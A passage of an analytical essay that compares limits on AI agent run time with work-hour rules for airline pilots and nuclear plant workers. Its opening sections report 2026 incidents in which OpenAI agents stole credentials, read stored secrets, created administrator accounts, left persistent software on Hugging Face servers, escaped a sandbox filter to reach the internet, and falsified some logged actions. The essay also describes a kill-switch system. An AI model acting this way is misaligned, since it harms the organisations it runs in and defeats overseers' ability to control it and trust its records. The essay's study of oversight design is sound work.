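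A person reviewing a run needs an accurate record, whether the review happens at a fixed time or after an alert. METR found that agents had falsified some actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and an engineer deciding whether to extend a run would want to know which is right.

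### Slow responses in July and September

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff first stopped agents five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. In that time, agents stole credentials from OpenAI's own systems, read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the company's servers. They stole the credentials and read the secrets at 14:43, so a stop within two and a half hours of the alarm would have prevented both. A run-time limit would have helped only if it had happened to expire that afternoon.

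OpenAI then paused much more than the runs involved. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said in a separate August post that many jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

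These pauses differ from a run-time limit because work resumes when certain conditions are met, not when someone grants more hours. The company set the conditions and decided when it had met them.

OpenAI also changed how it handles alarms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling close attention to agents' logs elementary. The expanded monitoring alerts staff at any hour to the most serious problems, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Like a good cap, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue, but it works only if staff follow it.

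On 20 September, an agent in a training run got through a gap in its sandbox's network filter and began sending questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan gives the times from OpenAI's report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The 30-minute rule appears to cover this kind of alarm. If so, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

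The agent therefore had access to the chatbot for about two hours and 42 minutes. A run-time limit could have prevented this only by ending the run before the first question, but it could have shortened the access, because an agent can't stay online after its run ends. A one-hour limit would certainly have cut off the access before the staff did. If the agent was equally likely to find the gap at any point in its run, the chance that an eight-hour limit would have done so is 2.7/8, or about one in three. Training also involves starting agents repeatedly, so the next one might have found the same gap unless someone had closed it.

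OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Training of the other models restarted on 1 October without an internet connection, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut a research job off from the models it uses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test, the job's software gets a unique ID from Control Room. Whenever the job needs a model's output, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission and returns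 output only if it does.

Control Room stops the job by withdrawing the permission. Once the engine rejects its requests, an agent can't choose another action. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores Control Room's responses to avoid checking with it for each of a huge number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI placed the check in the engine because research jobs use many different programs that change often, whereas the engines share a small amount of uniform code. Shutting down a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own software. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that this was already the case for research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt a great deal of harmless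 research, but letting the engines continue without it would be worse, because an agent could then escape its control by disabling it.

Control Room would have made a large difference in September. The Insider says that a second model, which monitors the one in training, detected that incident, and that such monitors can now order a stop themselves. If the monitor had ordered one when its alert went off, the agent would have lost access to its model within 13 minutes of its first question. On 19 July, an immediate order would have come more than two and a half hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. Control Room would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the staff on call decided not to stop anything.

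Cutting off the model also does not guarantee a safe stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a job may keep running without it. In July the agents installed software on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands, and OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's own systems. Someone still has to find and undo these changes after the agent stops. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

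Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the models that serve customers have a separate shutdown mechanism. Control Room would therefore not apply to a customer's migration agent.

CIOL reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a job to stop. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but the coverage of Control Room doesn't say who can approve a restart. Every job involving agents must now have a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to carry out, but the coverage doesn't say who approves that either. If the researcher who wants the results can give both approvals, the system is fast but provides little independent judgement.

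As Raj and CIOL describe it, a job keeps its permission until a person or a monitor withdraws it. Control Room could enforce a run-time limit with very little extra work by letting each permission lapse after, say, eight hours unless a named person who was not running the job had read the log and renewed it.

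## Airline pilots: extensions agreed by captain and airline

When a US airline wants its pilots to work past their daily limit, the airline and the captain must both agree. The captain's decision covers her own hours as well as her crew's. Tired pilots make more mistakes, but cancelling a flight costs the airline money and strands its passengers. The rules therefore let the airline and the captain negotiate some limits but not others.

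### What the US rules limit

The rules for passenger flights are in Part 117 of the US aviation regulations, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces them.

Part 117 limits both flight time and the flight duty period. Flight time is roughly the time the aircraft spends moving, and a crew of two may fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when they report for work. The flight duty period starts when a pilot reports and ends when the aircraft parks after her last flight, so it also includes preparation, delays and the waits between flights. Its maximum depends on the starting time and the number of flights. These are some of the values for a two-pilot crew, in hours:

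| Scheduled start | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

In June 2026, *Table B to Part 117* still had the same values in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. Pilots who start at night get the shortest flight duty periods because they work through the hours when people are sleepiest, which the rules put between 02:00 and 05:59. A pilot who hasn't adjusted to the local time zone gets 30 minutes less. Extra pilots allow a longer period because they can take turns sleeping. With four pilots and a proper bunk, it can reach 19 hours.

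Cumulative limits also restrict a pilot to 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 consecutive hours (a week) and 190 in any 672 (four weeks). Flight time may not exceed 100 hours in four weeks or 1,000 in 365 days. Work for other airlines counts too. These windows move forward continuously, so starting a new week doesn't clear the total the way restarting the server clears Docker's budget counter.

Before each flight duty period, the airline must give the pilot at least 10 consecutive hours of rest, with an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. The pilot must also have had 30 consecutive hours off in the previous week.

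Time a pilot spends waiting usually counts as work. The FAA's *FDP Extensions and Cumulative Limits* (2015), a legal letter to the Air Line Pilots Association, discusses a pilot whose airline cancelled her remaining flights and then had her stand by at the airport for five hours in case another came up. The five hours counted towards her cumulative limits even though she wasn't given another flight. Time a pilot spends travelling as a passenger after her last flight doesn't count towards those limits.

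A pilot can be too tired to fly even when she is within every limit. Each pilot must therefore state before each flight that she is fit for duty, and the airline must not let her continue if she reports that she is too fatigued. She can't work longer than the rules permit, even if she judges herself fit to do so.

An airline can also ask the FAA to approve different limits as part of a fatigue risk management system. The system must monitor how tired crews are and be at least as safe as the standard rules. This lets an airline schedule longer duties, which ordinary extensions do not allow.

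### Before and after takeoff

Section 117.19 of the rules allows a flight duty period to be extended only in "unforeseen operational circumstances", such as unforecast weather, a mechanical fault or an air traffic delay that nobody could reasonably have expected.

If the problem arises before takeoff, the captain and the airline may together extend a pilot's flight duty by up to two hours, but not past the cumulative limits on flight duty. A pilot can have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before the next 30-hour rest. The airline must report any overrun of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within 10 days and explain why it happened. If the cause was within the airline's control, the report must also describe what the airline will change, and the airline must make the change within 30 days of the extension.

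If the problem arises after takeoff, the captain and the airline may extend the duty period for as long as the crew needs to land safely at the next destination or an alternate airport, even if this breaks the cumulative limits. Within 10 days, the airline must report any overrun of more than 30 minutes and any breach of the cumulative limits on flight duty.

The limit on flight time is less flexible. Nobody may extend it before takeoff. Pilots may exceed it only when something unforeseen and beyond the airline's control happens in the air, and only by as much as they need to land.

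The rules are stricter before takeoff because a refusal then only delays or cancels the flight, whereas an aircraft in the air can't stop where it is. An airline can't dispatch a flight it already expects to exceed the limit and rely on the more generous rule, since that rule covers only problems that arise after takeoff.

The database migration reaches a similar turning point when the engineer locks the old database. Until then, she can postpone the job with little harm. Once it is locked, an equivalent rule would let the agent exceed its cap to reach a safe stop, but not to start another batch of records.

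The rule that a pilot can have only one long extension is hard to reconcile with the freedom to keep flying. Airlines asked the FAA what would happen if a crew had already used its long extension and discovered in the air that it needed another. The agency repeated in a 2013 clarification, quoted in its *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 CFR § 117.19(a)(1) and (2)* (2017), that a crew can take only one. It strongly recommended that airlines add slack to the schedules of pilots who have used theirs and give them a 30-hour rest as soon as possible. This advice is sensible, but it helps only before takeoff.

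### One duty day

Suppose a captain reports at 06:00 for four flights with one other pilot. The table limits their duty to 12 hours, so it must end by 18:00. The airline has scheduled the last arrival for 17:10. Shortly before the fourth flight, an unforecast thunderstorm closes the airport. The airline now expects the plane to leave at 16:55 and park at 18:45, which is 45 minutes past the limit.

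The captain and the airline could extend the day to 20:00 at most, but they first have to check the weekly total. In the 168 hours ending at 18:45, the captain has 47 hours of flight duty from before today. Today's duty would add 12 hours and 45 minutes, for a total of 59 hours and 45 minutes, just below the limit of 60. The other pilot has worked less that week. Both pilots feel alert and state that they are fit, the captain and the airline agree to the extension, and the flight leaves at 16:55.

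Near the destination, a disabled aircraft blocks the runway. The flight circles for 25 minutes and parks at 19:10. The captain's duty has lasted 13 hours and 10 minutes, and her weekly total is 60 hours and 10 minutes. If the airline had expected a 19:10 arrival before takeoff, the rules would have barred her from the flight because her weekly total would have exceeded 60 hours, even though a 70-minute extension is within the two-hour maximum. Because the runway closed while she was in the air, the overrun is lawful, and it would have been lawful even if she had parked at 20:30.

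The airline must now send the FAA a report, and the captain can't take another long extension until she has had 30 consecutive hours off. If she had refused the extension, the airline would have had to find another pilot or cancel the flight.

The captain can exceed the daily limits without the airline's agreement in some emergencies and on some flights under government contracts, where there may be no relief crew or safe place to rest. According to the eCFR's *Emergency and government sponsored operations*, the captain may fly only to the closest place where another crew can take over or the current crew can rest. The crew must then rest for as long as they were on duty, up to 24 hours.

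### Why the captain can't agree in advance

The captain and the airline must agree to each extension once they know they need it. In a 2015 letter, the FAA rejected one airline's policy of treating every extension of less than 30 minutes as approved in advance, which the pilots' union had asked about. For extensions of up to 30 minutes, the airline and captain may use the captain's statement that she is fit to fly as the record of her agreement, but the agreement itself can't be automatic. The FAA argued that airlines would otherwise build the extra time into their schedules, and a 12-hour limit would in practice become 12 and a half hours.

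If the captain agreed at 06:00, the airline would also learn very little about whether the extension is safe, because she wouldn't yet know how tired she'd be at 18:00 or what the weather would be like.

A captain can refuse an extension and not fly without breaking the rules. In a 2014 letter to Manuel Garciglia, the FAA explained that an extension is almost always optional because the airline and the captain can cancel the flight instead.

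The same letter discusses how serious a disruption has to be. Part 117 defines an unforeseen circumstance as an unplanned event "of insufficient duration to allow for adjustments to schedules". The FAA reads this phrase as excluding brief events, although the wording seems to describe events too brief for the airline to reschedule around. A five-minute air traffic delay, for example, doesn't justify a two-hour extension. The agency declined to set a minimum length and required only that the event be long enough to reasonably justify the extension. The captain and the airline therefore have to use a good deal of judgement, often in a hurry.

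Repeated requests are a further difficulty. In 2017 the union described a captain who agrees to a 45-minute extension before takeoff, then learns the flight needs another 45 minutes. The union thought a second agreement would break the rule against taking two long extensions. The FAA disagreed, because an extension only counts once the crew has worked the extra time. The airline may therefore ask repeatedly before takeoff, provided the total stays within two hours. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but a captain who has already agreed once may find it harder to refuse the second time. The two-hour maximum protects her better than any rule about the number of requests would, because without it she might agree in small steps to a total she would have refused if asked for it all at once.

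In January 2026 the FAA told its inspectors how to judge extensions after the fact. Its notice, *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), separates whether an airline foresaw an event from whether it could have foreseen it. If an airline fails to check weather reports that clearly show a severe storm, the storm is unforeseen, but the failure was within the airline's control. The same distinction applies to how the airline responds. In the example above, the thunderstorm was a genuine surprise, but if a rested pilot had been available at the airport and the airline had chosen the extension anyway, an inspector could treat that choice as within its control.

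The airline may state what it foresaw, but the FAA decides what was within the airline's control and whether the corrective action is adequate. Inspectors can also ask whether similar extensions have become less common since that action. This is a stronger check than requiring a written reason, because another organisation reads the reason and can reject it. However, the review happens after the flight, and the main consequence in the notice is that the airline must improve its procedures. Inspectors don't have to enter reports that need no follow-up into the agency's tracking system, so an airline that takes many individually defensible extensions may be harder to notice.

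### Commander's discretion in Europe

In the European Union, the captain, whom the rules call the commander, makes the decision alone. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 83/2014* (2014) lets her extend the maximum flight duty period by up to two hours, or three with extra pilots, if unforeseen circumstances arise when or after the crew reports for duty. If something unexpected happens after takeoff on the last flight, she may exceed that limit and continue to the destination or an alternate airport. Before deciding, she must ask every crew member how alert they are. If the circumstances could lead to severe fatigue, she must shorten the duty period or lengthen the rest.

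The captain in the example would also have had a 12-hour limit in Europe. She could have extended her duty by 45 minutes without the airline's consent, and her report would have gone only to the airline. After the blocked runway added another 25 minutes, the extension would have exceeded an hour, so the airline would have had to add its comments to the report and send a copy to the national authority within 28 days.

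Removing the airline's formal agreement takes away only limited protection, because the airline usually wants the flight to go. In both systems, the main safeguard is a captain who feels free to refuse. The European rules support the captain by requiring airlines to have a non-punitive process for the use of discretion. EASA's *Commander’s discretion ORO.FTL.205(f)* (2018), a guidance page from the EU's aviation safety agency, adds that airlines should leave enough slack in their schedules that captains don't have to use discretion routinely.

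The binding rule on schedules is weaker than that advice. An airline must change a schedule or its crewing if more than 33% of the schedule's duties exceed the maximum during a season. In a schedule of 90 duties, 29 could exceed the maximum without the airline having to change either.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants commanders to use their power to extend duty hours sparingly. In its guide *EASA FTL Commander's Discretion*, the ECA describes an extension as "a bet on the future with a high degree of uncertainty". It stresses that the rules let the commander assess whether two extra hours could be safe on that day, with that crew, but don't establish that they are. The guide also reproduces EASA's advice to avoid using discretion at an airline's home base, where standby crews should be available, and says that a commander may never use it to exceed the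 cumulative limits.

There is some evidence that airlines press crews to accept extensions. *The first year of EASA FTLs*, an article by Roberts for the British pilots' union, reports that some airlines were handing pilots a request for an extension when they arrived for work. The UK regulator told the union that this should not happen, and that an airline that knows about a long delay in advance should consider keeping the crew at home. This is the union's account, but it shows how an airline can plan to use extensions that are meant for unforeseen events.

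In July 2023, the consultancy Baines Simmons surveyed nearly 6,900 pilots from 31 countries for the European Cockpit Association (ECA) (Agence Europe, *Risk of pilot fatigue poorly managed, according to an ECA report*). TravelDailyNews reports that nearly one in five had used discretion to extend their duty at least twice in the previous four weeks. More than 60% were at least somewhat concerned that refusing an extension would have negative consequences.

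These figures need some caution because a pilots' association published them, and tired or dissatisfied pilots may have been more likely to respond. July is also a busy month. Some pilots probably extended willingly, to get home or to avoid stranding passengers, and those who worried about consequences did not necessarily suffer them. But the worry itself matters because the system relies on pilots being willing to say no. Reporting may not help much either. According to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023), only 11% of the pilots thought their fatigue reports had led to changes that improved safety.

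Two years later, African Pilot's *European Cockpit Association Releases New Guidelines on Commander's Discretion* (2025) reported that the association was still warning airlines not to use discretion as a substitute for planning. An engineer whose manager wants a migration finished by morning could face similar pressure, and requiring her to sign the override would not by itself relieve it.

### India's exemption for IndiGo

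In December 2025 an Indian regulator lifted some pilot limits for a whole fleet. The second phase of India's new duty-time rules had taken effect on 1 November and limited each pilot to two night landings. IndiGo, which operates about two-thirds of the country's domestic flights, had too few pilots to keep to its timetable under the new rules. It cancelled more than 550 flights on 4 December and all its departures from Delhi the next day.

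That Friday, at IndiGo's request, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) exempted the airline's Airbus A320 fleet from two provisions until 10 February 2026. National Herald's *DGCA temporarily eases FDTL rules to help IndiGo recover from severe flight* reports that the exemption raised the limit on night landings from two to six and lifted a ban on more than two consecutive night duties. It also moved the end of the official night from 06:00 to 05:00 (Central Chronicle's *DGCA grants IndiGo relaxation in night-duty rules for pilots*). The DGCA would review IndiGo's progress, including its hiring of pilots, every 15 days.

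The South First's *As IndiGo meltdown continues, DGCA drops weekly rest rule from revised FDTL* reports that on the same day the DGCA withdrew a separate provision, which had stopped airlines from counting pilots' leave as weekly rest. The withdrawal changed the rule itself instead of suspending it for one airline until a fixed date.

The DGCA insisted that the exemption "in no way amounts to dilution of safety requirements", according to Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions*. That is hard to accept, because if two night landings was a safety limit, six was a relaxation of it, whatever the reason. A better defence is that the limit was only five weeks old and that enforcing it would have stranded a very large number of passengers, with too few seats on other airlines to carry them. Reviewing the airline's hiring every 15 days could show whether it was recovering, but not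 whether its pilots were becoming dangerously tired.

The exemption also rewarded poor planning. The aviation ministry said IndiGo had underestimated how many pilots the new rules would require, and the German broadcaster DW reported that other airlines had not had similar problems. Airlines that had prepared for the rules had to keep obeying them while their largest competitor did not. Vajiram & Ravi's *DGCA Steps In* (2025), a summary from an Indian exam-coaching company, reports a backlash from pilots and rival airlines. Opposition politicians demanded a parliamentary debate about the disruption.

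This override differed from a captain's extension because the airline knew the new rules were coming and had not been surprised by a storm or mechanical fault. Under the FAA's approach, the shortage would clearly have been within its control. IndiGo obtained relief largely because it was so big that stopping it would have harmed the public. A company whose agents handled two-thirds of a country's payments would have the same advantage.

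The DGCA did cut IndiGo's winter schedule and fine the airline. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* reports that the regulator found IndiGo had over-optimised its operations and prepared badly for the rules. Singh (2026), in *DGCA Exemption for IndiGo on 'Pilot Rest Periods' Ends Today*, puts the fine at 222 million rupees and total cancellations at more than 5,500. Singh also reports that IndiGo had no spare crew in December and had raised its reserve to 3% by February. The exemption ended on 10 February as planned, and News On AIR's *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (2026) reports that the regulator then required the airline to comply fully with the rules.

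## Nuclear plant workers: written waivers for safety reasons

An American nuclear plant may waive a worker's work-hour limits without asking the regulator, but only if a manager finds that the extra work is necessary for safety or security and a supervisor finds that the worker is fit to do it. The plant must record the reasons for both findings. It can't waive the limits just to keep to a timetable, as India's regulator did for IndiGo.

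### Hours, breaks and averages

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets limits on working hours in Part 26, Subpart I, of its regulations. *Work hours*, a section of that subpart in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits a worker to 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Workers must also have ten hours off between shifts, or eight when their crew is changing schedules, and 34 consecutive hours off in any nine days. Breaks during a shift count as work unless the worker has a reasonable chance to sleep and a suitable place to do it.

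The limits cover people who operate or maintain equipment important to public safety, guard the site or fill certain emergency roles on each shift. Barry Quigley, a nuclear worker whose 1999 petition led to the rules, wanted them to cover everyone subject to the industry's drug and alcohol testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* recounts the industry's reply that many jobs are very unlikely to contribute to an accident even if the person doing them is tired. One example was an engineer calculating how much power an emergency generator must supply. The NRC did not apply the limits to such engineers. A company could similarly limit an agent that writes directly to a live database but not one that drafts a plan for an engineer to check.

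To prevent fatigue from building up over weeks, each plant must choose between two further limits. It can give workers a minimum number of days off, which depends on their job and the length of their shifts, or keep them to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

The average was added later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011) explains that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, found the days-off rule too complicated and petitioned to replace it with a 54-hour average over each calendar quarter. Erik Erb, a security officer, also petitioned for fewer compulsory days off for guards on 12-hour shifts, and 91 other officers endorsed his petition.

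The NRC chose a six-week averaging period instead of a quarter and required it to move forward one week at a time. With fixed blocks, a plant could have scheduled three weeks of 36 hours followed by three of 72, then started the next block with three more weeks of 72. Each block would average 54 hours, but the worker would have had six 72-hour weeks in a row. An agent's monthly token budget has the same weakness if it resets on the first of the month, because the agent could use two months' allowance within a few days.

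Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected that averaging work hours would loosen the rule and increase fatigue. The NRC conceded that guards and some others could work more hours in six weeks than before, but expected the rolling six-week period and more flexible schedules to compensate.

Both limits are looser during an outage, when a reactor is shut down for work such as refuelling. For the first 60 days, maintenance workers on outage jobs need only one day off in any seven. They can work six 12-hour shifts every week for about two months without exceeding any limit.

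### How a plant grants a waiver

Under section 26.207 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Waivers and exceptions*, an operations shift manager must first determine that the waiver is necessary to prevent or mitigate "a condition adverse to safety", or a security shift manager must determine that it is necessary to keep the site secure. A senior site manager with signing authority can make either determination. Finishing an outage early and selling more electricity are not grounds for a waiver.

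A supervisor must then assess the worker face to face and find reasonable assurance that she can do the extra work safely and competently. The supervisor must be trained in fatigue and qualified to direct the work. If nobody on site is qualified to direct it, a supervisor qualified to oversee it may do the assessment. The supervisor must consider at least the worker's work over the past 14 days, the time of day, and whether a lapse could affect functions important to safety. The supervisor must also decide whether she may work only under certain conditions, such as having a colleague check each step.

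The supervisor can't assess the worker more than four hours before the extra work begins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, which gives its staff's informal views, uses the example of a worker whose unusual skills are needed to repair safety equipment. If she started at 07:00, she would reach the 16-hour limit at 23:00, so the supervisor could assess her no earlier than 19:00. An assessment at the start of her shift would be as uninformative as a captain's agreement to an extension made on reporting for duty.

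Finally, the plant must document the circumstances that made the waiver necessary, the work and period it covers, and the basis for each determination.

Judging need and fitness separately prevents a waiver from being granted to an exhausted worker because the repair is urgent, or for a routine job because the worker is alert. The engineer who reads the migration log at 02:00 can easily confuse the two, since she may be so relieved that the repairs are working that she never asks whether they have to be finished that night. The rule gives the two judgements to different roles, although it doesn't expressly forbid one person from filling both.

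For a job lasting several days, the NRC's staff say that a manager can decide once that waivers are needed, but a supervisor must assess each worker again before each work period. A waiver also ends when it is no longer needed. In another of the staff's examples, one guard stays for a second shift under a waiver, while a colleague comes in on his day off and doesn't need a waiver. Halfway through the shift, the plant no longer has to staff one of their two posts. The guard working under the waiver should go home, even though the plant had approved the waiver for the whole shift.

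Plants must use waivers only for circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled, but this requirement applies only "to the extent practicable". A plant that is short of staff through its own fault can therefore still get a waiver if safety depends on the work. That seems right, since refusing would leave the unsafe condition in place, but somebody has to look for patterns afterwards. Each year the plant must review everyone who received more than one waiver and consider whether it employs enough people.

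### Refusals and emergencies

A plant can extend a nuclear worker's hours without her consent, unlike an airline captain's, but she can declare herself too tired to work. If she does this while working under a waiver or being assessed for one, section 26.209 requires the plant to immediately take her off the duties that the limits cover. If other rules require her to stay at her post, the plant must act at once to find a replacement.

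The Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions* requires each plant to have a procedure for these declarations, including what happens if the worker disputes the result of a fatigue assessment. The plant must also describe the disciplinary action it may take after an assessment. The possibility of discipline may deter abuse, but it could also discourage a tired worker from speaking up. Many European pilots had a similar worry about refusing an extension.

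The limits stop applying, without a waiver, during an emergency declared under the plant's emergency plan. According to the NRC's staff, travel becomes unsafe before a hurricane when sustained winds exceed 40 miles per hour, but plants typically don't declare even the lowest level of emergency until winds reach 74. Plants therefore keep essential staff on site, sometimes for days, before the exception applies. In 2009 the NRC allowed its inspectors to overlook the resulting violations if the plant met certain conditions, such as giving off-duty staff somewhere to rest.

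In March 2026 the NRC also let some plants assess workers for waivers by video or other electronic means. The change applies to plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules designed mainly for advanced reactors. A trained person must be in the room with the worker, because a supervisor watching remotely can miss signs of impairment that are obvious in person.

### Why the number of waivers fell

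Before 2008 the NRC had only guidelines on working hours, which it could not enforce. *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives waiver counts from an analysis by the NRC's research office. In 2000 some plants were issuing more than 7,500 waivers a year, and about a third of plants were issuing more than 1,000. In 2010, the first full year of the binding rules, all the operating reactors together recorded 3,800. By 2015 the total had fallen another 91%, to 338.

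Lochbaum wrote this for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group that had long criticised the NRC over fatigue, so he had little reason to exaggerate the rule's benefits. But a fall in waivers does not necessarily mean that people worked fewer hours. Plants could have issued fewer waivers because the rule covered fewer people or allowed fewer reasons for them, or because plants scheduled work better or failed to report some waivers.

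The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Section 26.207*, written to estimate the cost of the new rule, helps to separate these explanations. It examined 1,865 waivers that six plants had granted in 2003 and 2004, and sorted them by how the new rule would treat them. Adding up its categories gives this result:

| Under the new rule | Waivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The plant would no longer need a waiver | 506 | 27% |
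| The waiver would still be allowed | 20 | 1% |
| The waiver would not be allowed | 1,339 | 72% |

The 506 include waivers for engineers, whom the new limits don't cover, and for workers who had exceeded the old guideline of 24 hours in 48 but not the new limit of 26. Even if all of these people kept working the same hours, the count would drop by more than a quarter.

The 1,339 waivers are different, because a plant that obeyed the rule would have had to hire more people, rearrange shifts or let the work take longer. The NRC expected this to cost an average plant about $26,000 a week during shutdowns and $1,100 a week at other times. The old waivers were mostly for convenience. Of the 1,127 for outage tasks, 827 were for jobs with no direct effect on when the reactor could restart. The six plants may not have been typical, and the sample included a lot of outage time, but so few waivers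 met the new standard that a better sample would probably not change the conclusion.

This explains why the count fell when the rule took effect, but not why it kept falling. The permitted grounds did not change from 2010 to 2015, but in 2011 plants became able to switch from the days-off rule to the 54-hour average. This may have made some waivers of the days-off rule unnecessary without anyone working less. The plants' annual reports could show how often this happened, because they count waivers of each limit separately. The forms for individual plants are public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2015 Annual Fatigue Reports* (2016) links to the forms for 2015.

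According to Lochbaum, the NRC's research office concluded that plants had learned to manage their shifts within the rule. This is plausible, because a plant that has to find a manager, a supervisor and a written safety reason for each waiver has a strong incentive to arrange cover in advance. The 2015 figures also suggest that few of the remaining waivers involved equipment failures. One plant, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, accounted for 69 of the 338 waivers, and 54 of those were for a mock attack to test its guards.

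Under-reporting is harder to rule out. Plants must keep records of both hours and waivers for at least three years, so an inspector can compare them, but unlogged hours appear in neither. Lochbaum mentions no evidence of unlogged hours. A plant reports only waivers under which someone worked, which lowers the total, but it must count every limit exceeded in every work period, which raises it. If four people each exceed one limit on each of two shifts of the same repair, the plant reports eight waivers, even if a single form covers them all.

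The rule probably reduced long hours, though by less than the fall in waivers suggests. Even a perfect count of waivers would be a poor measure of fatigue, because a maintenance worker on six 12-hour shifts a week never needs one.

### Pandemic exemptions

In March 2020 the NRC offered to exempt plants from all of these limits, case by case, if they used other controls on fatigue. ABC News' *US allowing longer shifts at nuclear plants in pandemic* reports that the substitute limits allowed up to 86 hours of work in seven days, and up to 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts, for 60 days. Seven 12-hour shifts total 84 hours, so the weekly limit left only two hours for overruns. The NRC could revoke an exemption, and its inspectors were to watch for exhausted staff.

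The industry's case was partly about safety. With two large crews instead of five or six, fewer workers would come into contact with each other, and a plant would be less likely to lose its qualified operators to the virus all at once. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the idea "alarming" and urged the NRC to check whether fourteen 12-hour days in a row were the best way to limit infection. His question was good because the longer schedule increased the risk of fatigue to reduce the risk of infection, and the industry also had a commercial interest in keeping its plants running.

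The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements* also justifies the flexibility by the country's need for reliable electricity in a national emergency. Under the NRC's waiver rule, a shift manager can't waive a limit for that reason, but the NRC itself could exempt the plant. This division of authority is sensible because the regulator can weigh the needs of the whole country and doesn't sell electricity. For requests after the end of 2020, the NRC asked plants to justify the hardship and provide information on the possible cumulative effects of their exemptions.

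### The 2026 proposal to loosen the rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would let plants use controls like those of 2020 without asking first. It responds to a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The new exception would apply when staff have to stay on site because of an event such as a severe storm, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure. A plant would need the NRC's permission only to continue beyond 60 days.

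This would close the hurricane gap and spare supervisors from assessing workers one by one while a storm approaches. But 60 days is far longer than most storms require, and the plant alone would decide whether the conditions existed. Because the proposed definition refers to risks to the "safe, secure, and continuous operation of the facility", the wish to keep generating electricity would influence that decision.

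The proposal would also extend remote assessments to existing plants, again with a trained person in the room. A separate proposal from May 2026 goes further for microreactors and other small designs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, some operators could write their own fitness-for-duty programme if they showed, for instance, that no credible operator or maintenance error could expose anyone to more than 1 rem of radiation, a fairly low dose. The NRC would have to agree that the programme suited the risk. The reasoning is similar to that for leaving engineers out of the limits, since fatigue matters less where mistakes can do little harm.

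*NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the public meeting where NRC staff presented the June proposal. Comments closed two weeks later, on 27 July. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 11 January 2027 for the final rule.

One of the smaller changes would end the annual reports on waivers. The NRC argues that waivers have become less common since 2009, that this shows the limits work, and that its inspectors could still examine each plant's records. It gives no yearly totals to support the claimed decline. If the reports end, the public will no longer be able to check whether waivers are still falling, including at plants that start using the new 60-day exception.

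## Train crews and truck drivers: near-absolute clocks and emergency exemptions

An American freight crew that reaches 12 hours on duty has to stop, even if its train is an hour from the terminal. The railroad and the crew can't agree to an extension, as an airline and a captain can, and no manager can sign a waiver, as one can at a nuclear plant. Truck drivers also have daily limits, but they can extend them in bad weather, and the government can suspend the limits in an emergency. One suspension during the pandemic lasted 31 months.

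### Twelve hours on a train

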